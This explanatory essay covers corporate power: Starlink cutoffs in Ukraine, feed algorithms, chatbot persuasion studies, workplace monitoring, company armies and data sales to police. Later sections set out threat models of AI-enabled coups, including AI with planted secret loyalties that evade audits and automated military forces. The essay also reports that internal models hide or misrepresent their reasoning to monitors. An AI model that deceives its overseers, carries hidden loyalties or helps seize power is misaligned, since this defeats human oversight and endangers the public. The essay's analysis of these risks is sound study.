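A company can close someone's account, choose what appears on their screen, set the pace of their job or sell them something they can't easily replace. This gives it more control when people badly need what it offers and can't get it elsewhere.

### Cutting people off

Banks freeze accounts, app stores remove developers, and messaging services ban users. A company can do this by changing a setting on its own computers, without having to find or approach the person. Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is an extreme case because the customer was an army at war.

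Ukraine's forces came to rely on Starlink after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) carries a Reuters investigation into an outage in September 2022, when Ukrainian troops were advancing near Kherson. Three people familiar with the order said that Musk told an engineer to cut coverage there and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. They believed he feared Russian nuclear retaliation. Surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said the outage stopped troops from surrounding a Russian position at Beryslav, although Ukraine later retook the town.

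SpaceX called the investigation inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it. In a separate episode that also involved a military decision, Musk says he refused a Ukrainian request for Starlink coverage around Crimea before a planned attack on Russian ships. In 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink for drone attacks.

Ukraine faced new limits in October 2026, but this time the order seems to have come from a government. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that on 14 October, drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing connection above 160 km/h. The threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and rose again the day after. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) reports that three officials told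 Reuters the order came from inside the White House, which was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries. A senior American official denied that the president had made such a request. Musk said the US government owns and controls Starshield and so decides on any limits.

Only the 2022 outage is good evidence of corporate power, because in 2026 the American government was apparently using a company's network to put pressure on another country.

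### Choosing what people see

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff gave the best-known account of how companies profit from watching people. Firms such as Google and Facebook record what their users do. They use some of the data to improve their services and the rest, which Zuboff calls "behavioural surplus", to predict what people will do next. They sell advertisers the benefit of those predictions.

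Zuboff argues that competition pushes companies from predicting behaviour to shaping it, because predictions are safest when the company can help make them come true. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game that steered players towards shops and restaurants that had paid for the visits. She contrasts this kind of power with that of totalitarian regimes, which use terror and want people to believe in them. The companies don't much care what people believe as long as their behaviour makes money.

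The writer Cory Doctorow replied in 2020 that Zuboff takes the advertising industry's boasts too seriously, and that monopoly gives these companies more power than mind control does. Experiments can partly settle this disagreement. Zuboff discusses one from 2012, when Facebook secretly hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users. The share of positive or negative words in people's own posts changed by about a tenth of a percentage point at most. This effect is less alarming than Facebook's ability to run the experiment without asking users.

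A later experiment on Musk's social network X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), found larger effects on political views. The researchers paid American users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on one of two randomly assigned feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts and added others from accounts the user didn't follow. In all, 4,965 people finished the study.

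Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved an overall index of their political views by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%. But the switch had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

Switching off X's algorithm did not move people's views back. This matches an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, which also found no political effect from switching to a chronological feed. About three times as many people in the X study began on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still see after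 it is switched off. If so, an algorithm can have changed people's views years before a study finds that switching it off has no effect.

The experiment doesn't show that Musk was steering anyone. Research found that the network's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, long before he bought it, when it was still called Twitter. Outsiders can also change what people see. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. People's feelings towards the opposing party changed by about two points on a 100-point scale.

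### Persuasion by chatbot

Chatbots can argue back, which makes them more persuasive than a fixed message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. The models were instructed to change the participants' minds, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people's agreement with a political statement by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

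Telling the model about the person's views and background added less than half a point on average, which is evidence against the fear that companies could use their data on people to find the argument most likely to sway each one. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence worked much better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a small open model to be about as persuasive as a large commercial one, so big AI companies have no monopoly on persuasive software. Their main advantage is that millions of people already talk to their chatbots.

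Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a company could do with that advantage. They built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

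The secret campaign moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, or about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, these shifts would have been worth about 1 and 21 percentage points. (The estimate of 1 point is too imprecise to rule out zero.)

One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy, 40% of the secret group never saw the policy mentioned. But this explains only a small part of the gap, because even those who saw it mentioned shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark probably persuades much less than a proper argument.

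A company could bias its chatbot more strongly than the researchers did, but people might notice. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments, and the episode quickly became a public embarrassment. Users found even the subtle chatbot in the experiment slightly more biased than the ordinary one.

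Small effects can matter in a close vote. Suppose five million opponents of a proposal use a chatbot that secretly argues for it, and one in a hundred changes sides. Those 50,000 people would shift the margin by 100,000 votes. However, the company would have to keep the campaign going for weeks without any employee, auditor or user exposing it.

### Watching and managing workers

Employers have more direct control, because they can give orders and punish people who disobey. In *Private Government* (2017), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that employers are a kind of government, as is anyone with this power over others. She calls a government private when the people under it have no say in how it uses its power. She points out that employers can fire most American workers for almost any reason, including what they say or do in their free time.

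Workers used to have some freedom because human supervisors couldn't watch everyone. Machines can reduce that freedom. In Amazon's French warehouses, workers carried scanners that recorded each item they handled. The system flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, since that might mean carelessness, and it logged pauses as short as a minute. In December 2023 the French data protection authority fined the company €32 million, partly because workers might have to justify every short break. Amazon rejected the findings and said it needed the data for safety, quality and efficiency.

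Monitoring workers closely does not necessarily make them work better. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 samples of workers. It found almost no correlation between monitoring and performance (−0.01) and a weak one between monitoring and stress (0.11), which means monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between workers. These are averages over many kinds of monitoring, and few of the studies involved software that also sets the pace of work or assigns shifts.

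Monitoring can be effective when an employer wants one specific thing that a machine can measure. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats et al., 2017) studied 42 hospitals that used electronic badges to check whether staff washed their hands. Handwashing rose sharply, then gradually declined. When the monitoring stopped, handwashing fell below its original level, perhaps because staff had come to do it for the monitoring. Chen and Zhan found that the effect of state surveillance on everyday rule-following in China also faded.

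Most employers presumably want productive workers more than obedient ones. If monitoring doesn't raise output, competition gives them a reason to drop it, but a manager who likes being in charge may keep it anyway.

### Relying on a few suppliers

Companies and public bodies can also become dependent. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, an American research and advocacy group, argues that AI concentrates power in the few firms that own the data, money and computing needed to build it. In 2023, new companies seemed likely to challenge the established ones, but the institute points out that they soon relied on those same firms for backing. Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic.

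The institute thinks that even a useful product can give its owner power over those who come to need it, so asking whether a particular chatbot is useful misses the point. Its example is Google, which added AI features to its office software for businesses in January 2025 and raised the price. A business that already kept its email, calendars and documents there could pay for features it hadn't asked for or move everything elsewhere.

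The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) that as hospitals, schools and government offices adopt AI, the firms that provide it acquire "quasi-governance roles", since their decisions about price and access affect whole societies. He worries especially about Europe, which regulates AI heavily but buys much of it from abroad.

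Both are works of advocacy and focus more on who owns the technology than on how often owners abuse their position. Dependence on a particular model also seems weaker than dependence on computing. When Anthropic banned the consultant who was building Mali's phone surveillance system, the system kept running on another model on the state's own computers. If one cloud company had owned every suitable computer, changing models would not have helped. AI Now considers the industry's power partly "inflated", because the leading companies were losing a lot of money in 2025.

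### How much protection is the right to leave?

Critics of Zuboff, Anderson and AI Now usually reply that people can go elsewhere. In a response printed in Anderson's book, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that employers compete for workers and so have to treat them fairly well. He adds that workers themselves want some rules, such as those against harassing colleagues. Anderson says that calling workers free because they can resign is like saying Mussolini was not a dictator because Italians could emigrate.

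The comparison is unfair to some employers, since changing jobs is usually easier than changing countries. But leaving always costs something, and a company can take advantage of that cost. Suppose moving to a rival service would cost a woman $600 in time, fees and lost contacts, and she expects to use the new service for 24 months. In general, if S is the cost of switching and T the number of months over which she can recover it, then

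how much worse the service can get before she leaves = S/T

In this example, the cost of switching works out to $25 a month. The company can raise its price by that much, or reduce the customer's privacy by an amount she values at $25 a month, before it is worthwhile for her to leave. If a new law makes rivals accept her files and contacts, so that switching costs only $120, the monthly figure falls to $5. It rises again if she expects to need the service for only a few months.

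Switching is harder still when people have to do it together. Someone who is the only one to leave a social network loses touch with everyone who stays, even if everyone on it would prefer a different one. A warehouse worker also gains little by resigning if every warehouse nearby uses the same scanners.

Competition is also better at preventing gradual decline than sudden interruption. Ukraine had reason to look for alternatives after September 2022, but four years later its drones were still losing their Starshield connections. *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the limits returned in November 2026, weeks after an earlier set had ended. By December, Ukraine was finding workarounds and its NATO allies wanted their own systems (Tucker and Lawrence, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, 2026). If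 a country with a wartime budget takes that long to reduce its dependence, an ordinary customer can't do much on the day a company cuts them off.

The chatbot experiment gives mixed evidence about whether users would leave. People in the secret persuasion group were less willing to continue with the chatbot or recommend it, both by about 0.11 standard deviations. But they used it as much as other participants during the study, perhaps because the researchers paid them to hold ten conversations a week.

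Law can help where leaving is difficult, but it tends to be slow. The American government sued Google over its search business in 2020, and a judge ruled in 2024 that the company had an illegal monopoly. A year later he ordered Google to share some data with competitors but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. AI Now had also counted the government's case against Meta as a major win, but Meta won the case in November 2025.

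### What companies need the state for

A government can lock a person up, tax her, conscript her and forbid her to leave the country. Companies can't normally do any of these things on their own authority. A private prison holds people only because a court or another public authority has sent them there. Software developers sometimes call the commission that an app store takes a tax, but a developer can avoid it by giving up the store, whereas a citizen can't avoid income tax by giving up the government. (A company with an army of its own would be a different matter.)

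Many company rules still depend on courts and police. A lender normally needs a court order to make an employer hand over part of a borrower's wages. A non-compete clause, which bars people from joining a rival after they resign, is a threat in Florida because courts there often enforce it. The same clause is usually unenforceable in California.

Immigration law can greatly increase an employer's power. In the United States, an H-1B visa ties a foreign worker's permission to stay to a job. A worker who loses that job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, get another visa or leave. Firing someone can therefore start a process that ends in deportation, even though the company itself can't deport anyone.

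Technology lets companies enforce some of their rules without asking the state. Some American car lenders install a device that stops the engine from starting if the borrower misses a payment. She may lose her way of getting to work before she can argue her case. To repossess the car, the lender still has to send someone, and it normally needs a court order if she has locked the car in her garage.

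## Could a company acquire armed force of its own?

Most companies can do no more than hire guards or ask a court to send an officer. A few have run police forces or armies. Those companies depended on governments for permission, and often for money or weapons, so a government could take the force away. An AI company would be a new kind of threat if it could acquire armed force without that dependence.

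### The East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on 31 December 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1661 Charles II added the right to send warships and to make war on non-Christian rulers. After the Company's troops defeated the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II and his allies, he let it collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa in 1765 in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more land for it to tax. By the 1810s it had roughly 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. Singh and Reuel mention the Company as an early example of a private firm that took on the powers of a state.

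Parliament took control of the Company in stages. In 1773 the Company ran out of money and needed a government loan of £1.4 million, and Parliament used the occasion to limit its dividends and reorganise its rule in India. An act of 1784 set up a government board to supervise the Company's political and military decisions. The Company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and gave up trading after 1833, which left it governing India on Britain's behalf. Many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the following year Parliament transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown. Thousands of its European soldiers protested about the terms of their transfer, but nobody fought to save the Company, and it closed in 1874.

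For decades the East India Company had a larger army than most kings, yet it never used it against the British government. One reason is that the army was in India, months away by sea, while the directors and shareholders lived in Britain, where Parliament could change the law or refuse them a loan.

### Company police and the Pinkertons

American employers had armed force on a smaller scale. Pennsylvania allowed railways to have their own police from 1865, and mines and ironworks from the next year. The governor issued commissions, at a dollar each, that gave these men police powers, but the companies chose and paid them. The police often used their powers against strikers. In 1931 Governor Gifford Pinchot ended the system by refusing to issue or renew commissions.

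The Pinkerton National Detective Agency supplied guards, strikebreakers and spies to employers across the country. In July 1892 Carnegie Steel hired about 300 of its agents to retake a steelworks at Homestead, Pennsylvania, from locked-out workers. The company wanted the county sheriff to deputise them, but they arrived by barge without that authority. At least ten people died in the gun battle that followed, and the agents surrendered. A few days later the governor sent about 8,500 state militiamen, which enabled Carnegie Steel to reopen the works with replacement workers.

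In 1893 Congress barred the federal government from employing Pinkerton agents, and many states restricted the use of armed guards from other states. The agency stopped spying on unions in 1937, during a Senate inquiry into employers' methods. The law had taken away only some of its business, so it survived as a security firm.

### The Wagner mutiny

The Wagner Group, a private army run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, never had a formal licence because Russian law bans mercenary work, but the government tolerated and funded it. Vladimir Putin said that the state had spent about 86 billion roubles, or roughly $1 billion, on pay and bonuses for Wagner's fighters in the year to May 2023. The Russian army also supplied Wagner's ammunition, and Prigozhin complained loudly when he thought it was sending too little.

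In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered groups like Wagner to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. On 23 June he mutinied. His men occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost unopposed, shot down several aircraft and drove towards Moscow. He called them back the next day, after the president of Belarus negotiated a deal. The ministry then collected Wagner's heavy weapons, and Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August.

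Prigozhin's small force got a long way because most other soldiers did nothing. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, draws on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain why this matters. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters have to convince the army that they have already won, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing it. Davidson thinks a tenth of the forces could be enough if the rest stayed passive. Most soldiers did stay passive during Prigozhin's mutiny, but few officers can have thought he had already won, because no senior commander publicly joined him and Putin went on television to call the mutiny treason.

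### Why arms makers don't stage coups

Companies have occasionally helped to overthrow governments. Davidson mentions the "banana republics", very poor countries where rich American fruit companies operated. He knows of no case in which a modern weapons manufacturer used its own products to seize power, and gives two reasons. A company that makes fighter planes has no pilots, since the people trained to use its weapons are soldiers with their own loyalties. Armed forces also buy from several manufacturers, which would have to conspire to seize power.

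AI could remove both obstacles. An autonomous weapon needs no pilot, so its maker in effect supplies the soldier as well as the equipment. If one company's AI were far better than any other, it might design most of a country's military systems, whichever firms built the hardware.

### Three routes

Forethought describes several ways the head of such a company might obtain force. All of them depend on AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

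In the first, the company gives its AI a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. The armed forces buy systems that use this AI or were designed by it. The systems pass their tests and obey their officers, but in a crisis they would obey the head of the company, who would then control publicly funded forces without having to raise any. Forethought worries most about a company that has automated its own research, because few people would then see how it trained its models, and each disloyal generation of models could help build the next.

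The second route is exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's. Davidson told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a company might be able to run hundreds of millions of copies of an expert-level AI. If its leader secretly took 1% of the computing power, he would have the equivalent of a million clever people working out how to seize power. Forethought treats this as a separate risk because it could arise even if no government had put AI in charge of weapons.

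The third way is to build or seize an automated force. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company grows rich from AI, builds factories and robots for ordinary business, and uses them to make weapons when the government tries to break it up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests that a company at the technological frontier could very quickly build an automated military from scratch. A company with much better hacking tools might instead take over the state's existing machines.

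The three routes make different assumptions:

| Route | What the AI has to do | What has to stay secret | How fast it has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalties | Design or run many military systems and serve a hidden master without slipping | The loyalty itself, from staff, auditors and the armed forces, perhaps for years | Slowly is fine, provided nobody finds out |
| Exclusive access | Outdo human experts and rival AI at strategy, hacking or weapons design | How the company's leaders are using it, and perhaps how good it is | Before a rival catches up |
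| Building or seizing a force | Replace engineers and factory workers, or break into military systems | The purpose of the work, until the force is ready | Before the government notices and responds |

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also assumes that the chief executive is hungry for power and decides to take the opportunity. Davidson says he would be very surprised if anyone were planning a coup now. He expects instead that people who want to lead the most important project will gradually convince themselves that nobody else can safely be in charge.

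### Can a company keep the secret?

Unlike a head of state, who can demand loyal machines openly, a company would have to hide what it was doing, and Davidson considers this its greatest handicap. Even if the company fooled every auditor at first, someone might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. He also doubts that one general-purpose model would control every drone. A modern military would have hundreds of specialised systems from different suppliers, and its own engineers would be looking for sabotage by foreign spies. Davidson thinks keeping hidden control over all these systems might prove impossible.

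He told 80,000 Hours that the models of the time were too crude to hide a loyalty from someone who could try a million inputs. Outside testing may be less reliable than that suggests. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that outside audits of small open models mostly missed a loyalty they had planted, but screening the training data revealed it. An army that wants to check what it is buying would therefore do well to insist on seeing the training data, which the seller controls.

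Employees are another obstacle. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 10% chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. If r is that chance and n the number of people who know, then

chance that nobody reports it = (1 − r)ⁿ

If each person in on a plot has a 10% chance of exposing it, the plot has about a 12% chance of staying secret with 20 people and a 73% chance with three. The main danger in automating a company's research is that fewer people need to be involved, because AI can do work that once required engineers who might object. Inspections work the same way. If inspectors visit a factory every month and have a 30% chance of noticing something each time, a conversion that takes six months has about a 12% chance of escaping notice, but one that takes a single month has a 70% chance. The chance of detection therefore depends heavily on how fast AI could build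 things.

These companies are currently not very good at keeping secrets. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with private debates at the two companies. A plot would involve fewer people than a debate about releasing models, but the people needed to carry it out are presumably among those who talk to reporters.

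### Could the chief executive trust the AI?

Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, suggested a different reason for hope. If a company can build an AI that is secretly loyal to its chief executive, the executive should worry that the AI is hiding something from him too. Even if he is 95% sure that it serves him, there is a 1 in 20 chance that he would be helping a hostile AI take over, and people who run AI companies already have comfortable lives that they would be putting at risk.

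Davidson was not convinced, because a company might have much better tests than outsiders and so have good reason to trust a system that outsiders couldn't check. It might also have decided to use its AI widely anyway, in which case the plot would add little to the risk. But he conceded that a plotter would want his systems in the armed forces before his rivals' systems, and that anyone worried about losing control of AI should hesitate to rush it into military use.

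The AI Futures Project recognises the same difficulty in its scenario. The scenario assumes that the AI reliably has the goals its developer intended and that those goals are hard for anyone to check. The group admits that these assumptions are in tension and says the chief executive may have to be "unreasonably confident".

Recent evidence strengthens Filan's argument. According to Mills, sources say that the companies' most advanced internal models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to satisfy the people monitoring them. A cautious person would not risk his freedom on such a model, but a reckless person might, and if he misjudged it, the result could be worse than an ordinary coup.

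### How large is the lead?

The same report gives some support to the idea of exclusive access. Mills writes that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. One unreleased Anthropic model has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. If the companies keep their best models internal, the public and perhaps most of the government will have only weaker ones. Forethought warns that auditors with weaker models could miss a secret loyalty.

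Keeping a model internal is also one way to protect the public from it, so the practice is not evidence of bad intentions. Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see the practice, told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

But a company can be ahead of the public without being ahead of its rivals. Here two companies have such models at the same time, so each has some ability to check what the other could do. Exclusive access in Forethought's sense requires one company, or a few people inside it, to be well ahead of everyone who has a reason to stop them.

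In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson explains how a small lead could grow. Spending on AI development has been tripling each year, which fewer and fewer companies can afford. A government might also merge the leading projects for security. The first company to automate AI research could speed up while its rivals still worked at the old pace. If it were three months ahead and its research became ten times faster, it would make 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace before a rival automated its own research.

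The leader then has a much better model, but its rival may still reach the same level in only three months. A plan that needs a year of factory building would take too long, unless the leader could hold its rivals back by buying up chips or lobbying for restrictions.

The comparison with a million clever people also needs caution, because copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, and because planning a coup depends on guessing how particular generals, judges and crowds will react, which is hard to practise. Davidson himself expects AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In the AXRP interview, he thought it much less clear that exclusive access to AI would be enough for a head of state without loyal machines in the armed forces.

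### Within reach of the police

Like the East India Company's directors, the people who run AI companies live under a government that can arrest them. Their data centres are large, cannot be moved quickly, and need a steady supply of electricity and new chips. Singh and Reuel write that a state could use this dependence by cutting a company off from the public electricity grid, restricting its access to semiconductors, or making it use data centres that the government controls. Threatening these measures might be enough to make a company comply.

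These powers work well against a company that is openly building an army. They are less useful against secret loyalties, because the company would appear to obey the law until its systems turned against the government, and by then the weapons would be on military bases. The powers also become harder to use as a government grows more dependent on the company. The US Defense Department has already bought AI from several leading firms. If hospitals, banks and the army's supply system all ran on one company's models, switching off its electricity would do great damage, and a government would hesitate to do it on suspicion alone.

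This kind of reliance still falls far short of giving a company control of weapons. An army that uses a model to summarise intelligence reports could keep fighting if it lost the service, although more slowly. The danger is greater if the same supplier's AI also designs the weapons and checks them for faults.

A company that wanted to build its own force would need enormous wealth as well. Davidson thinks it is "surprisingly plausible" that a company with a monopoly on advanced AI could become that rich. About half of the world's income goes to workers, and he estimates that at least 30% pays for mental work that AI could eventually do. If one company replaced all those workers and could charge almost as much as they had earned, much of that money might flow to it. But competition would push the price down, and a government could tax the profits.

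The plotters would also have to govern afterwards. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually returned power to a more democratic government, because so many of the groups the country needed to function had turned against them. A company whose AI and robots could do most of the country's work would be less vulnerable to strikes than those officers were. No company is close to having that capability now, especially for physical work.

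Davidson thinks the regular army could probably retake control after a coup if forces were closer to today's, unless the plotters had another source of legitimacy, such as the president's support. A company with that support would still depend on a politician's permission, much as Wagner did.

### How likely is it?

Several people have estimated the risk, but their estimates are personal judgements, with no record of similar events to check them against. Davidson told AXRP that if he had to pick a number for the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, he would say 10%, "but it's very made up". The figure covers every route, including a coup by the president, so it is not an estimate for companies alone.

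His explanation shows how rough the figure is. He thinks some of the necessary steps are likely, such as a few companies controlling the most powerful AI. He then imagines two doubtful steps, such as an executive deciding to do something outrageous and the plan working, and gives each a 40% chance. Multiplying these gives 16%. He calls that roughly 10%, then wonders whether it should be higher, since a company and a president are separate threats.

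On The Cognitive Revolution, he again guessed about 10%, this time for the next 30 years, compared with around 2% from political trends alone, ignoring AI. By those guesses, AI accounts for about four-fifths of the risk. He gave no figure for the next five years but said he could not rule it out.

Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI doesn't itself take over first. If the chance of an AI takeover is 10%, Davidson's rough figure, the overall range is 1.8% to 18%. The top of that range is higher than Davidson's estimate for coups of every kind in the United States, where most of the leading companies are. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the AI Futures Project sets no deadline and means a dictator of the whole world, but it is very unlikely that both are right.

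A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that a secretly loyal AI could raise a chief executive's odds of becoming dictator more than tenfold through subtle manipulation, such as adjusting what people see on social media. A tenfold increase would raise odds of one in 1,000 to about one in 100. The commenter had little confidence in this guess, which leaves out the possibility that the same AI controls weapons.

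## How do governments and companies use each other's power?

Most companies have no reason to seek armed force of their own, because governments will pay them well for other things. Police often don't know where to find the people they want to arrest. Phone, advertising and camera companies can't make arrests, but they hold detailed records of people's movements. The two sides trade in three main ways. Governments buy or demand the data that companies collect, and they pay companies to build surveillance systems and weapons. Governments also offer markets, data and legal protection to companies that do what they want.

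### From a phone app to a government agency

A location record can pass from a weather app to an immigration officer without a judge's approval. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two main ways the data leaves the phone. In the first, a data broker pays the app's developer to include code that sends the phone's location to the broker, sometimes even when the app isn't open. The second is advertising. When an app has space for an advert, an automated auction sells it within milliseconds. The request for bids may include the phone's coordinates and its advertising ID, a number that advertisers use to recognise the device. Many potential buyers receive the request, and those who lose the auction can still keep the data.

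Larger brokers combine these records and sell them on. Gravy Analytics sold mainly to businesses, while its subsidiary Venntel supplied federal agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, and Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency. Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* reports that the FBI, the Secret Service and the tax authorities have also bought location data. A phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office is usually easy to link to its owner, even if the data identifies it only by an advertising ID.

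### Why buying can avoid a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police who want to search private records usually need a warrant, which means persuading a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. Since the 1970s, however, courts have generally held under the third-party doctrine that people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as a bank. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records.

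In June 2026, the US Supreme Court widened that exception in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had obtained a warrant requiring Google to search for phones within 150 metres of the scene. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 metres, on average 720 times a day, compared with 101 for the records in *Carpenter*. The court ruled that obtaining even a short period of such data is a search. It also rejected the argument that Okello Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google store records of his movements. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

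In both cases the government forced a company to hand over data. Agencies argue that they need no warrant if the company sells the data willingly. Rahbar (2022), in *Laundering Data*, criticises these purchases but accepts that the Fourth Amendment doesn't regulate transactions on the open market. According to the article *End-Running Warrants*, the purchases don't break existing statutes either.

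Jake Laperruque, a privacy campaigner, compares these data purchases to police paying a landlord $100 for a spare key because they have no warrant to search the tenant's home. The government's best reply is probably that private buyers can get the same data, so officers who buy it use no special power. But the Supreme Court has now said that people don't really share their movements with a company just by using a phone. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think it makes little sense for a payment to change that. They seem right, since the officer learns the same things whether or not money changes hands. ICE has also argued that the data it buys is tied to advertising IDs, not phone numbers, but this is a weak defence because the IDs are easy to link to people.

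No court appears to have settled the question, according to Resch. People can't challenge a purchase they don't know about, and Chatrie's case had already taken seven years.

Courts have meanwhile continued to restrict the data that police can demand. In August 2026, Cushing reported in *3rd party doctrine* that a federal judge in Mississippi had upheld the rejection of four FBI applications for "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a particular cell tower. Rulings like this make buying data more attractive, as long as purchases remain exempt from the restrictions. A company can prevent both demands and purchases by not keeping the data. Google now stores Location History on users' own phones, so it has nothing to give police who ask who was near a crime scene.

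### Licence-plate cameras in court

Flock Safety, an American company founded in 2017, sells cameras that photograph every passing car. AI reads the plate and records the car's make, colour and details such as bumper stickers. UWCHR's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report by human rights researchers at the University of Washington, says the company advertises more than 80,000 cameras in 49 states. Its customers include shops and neighbourhood associations, many of which let the police see their data automatically.

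Judges disagree about whether police need a warrant to search this network. In Oklahoma, a deputy sheriff looked up a car because it had California plates (Reason, *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras still*, 2026). He entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, although he had not seen a violation. In October 2026, Judge Sara Hill ruled that his search violated the Fourth Amendment. In November, an Alabama judge, Bill Lewis, rejected her reasoning in a different case (Sanders, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, 2026). Lewis held that drivers can't expect privacy for journeys on public roads, and that Flock provides only "a snapshot of the suspect's location".

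Most courts have sided with Lewis. A California judge dismissed a lawsuit against San Jose's cameras the day after Hill's ruling. In January, a federal judge had upheld the use of more than 170 cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, and residents said they would appeal (Institute for Justice's *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision Upholding Norfolk’s License Plate Reader* (2026)). The American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief in that appeal in April (ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk*).

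Lewis's description fits a single photograph better than it fits the Oklahoma search, which returned more than 50 sightings in several states over a month. But that is fewer than two sightings a day, compared with 720 a day in Google's records, so plate readers reveal much less than phones do. The difference will shrink as Flock's customers install more cameras. Lewis refused to speculate about what the network might become, so under his approach someone would have to bring a new case once it was denser.

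### Software for immigration enforcement

Location data is more useful to ICE when it is linked to visa files, addresses and arrest records. In April 2025 the agency agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to deport, tracking people who leave without being deported, and managing each case. ICE awarded the contract without competition, arguing that Palantir had worked with the agency for more than a decade and that nobody else could deliver the system in time.

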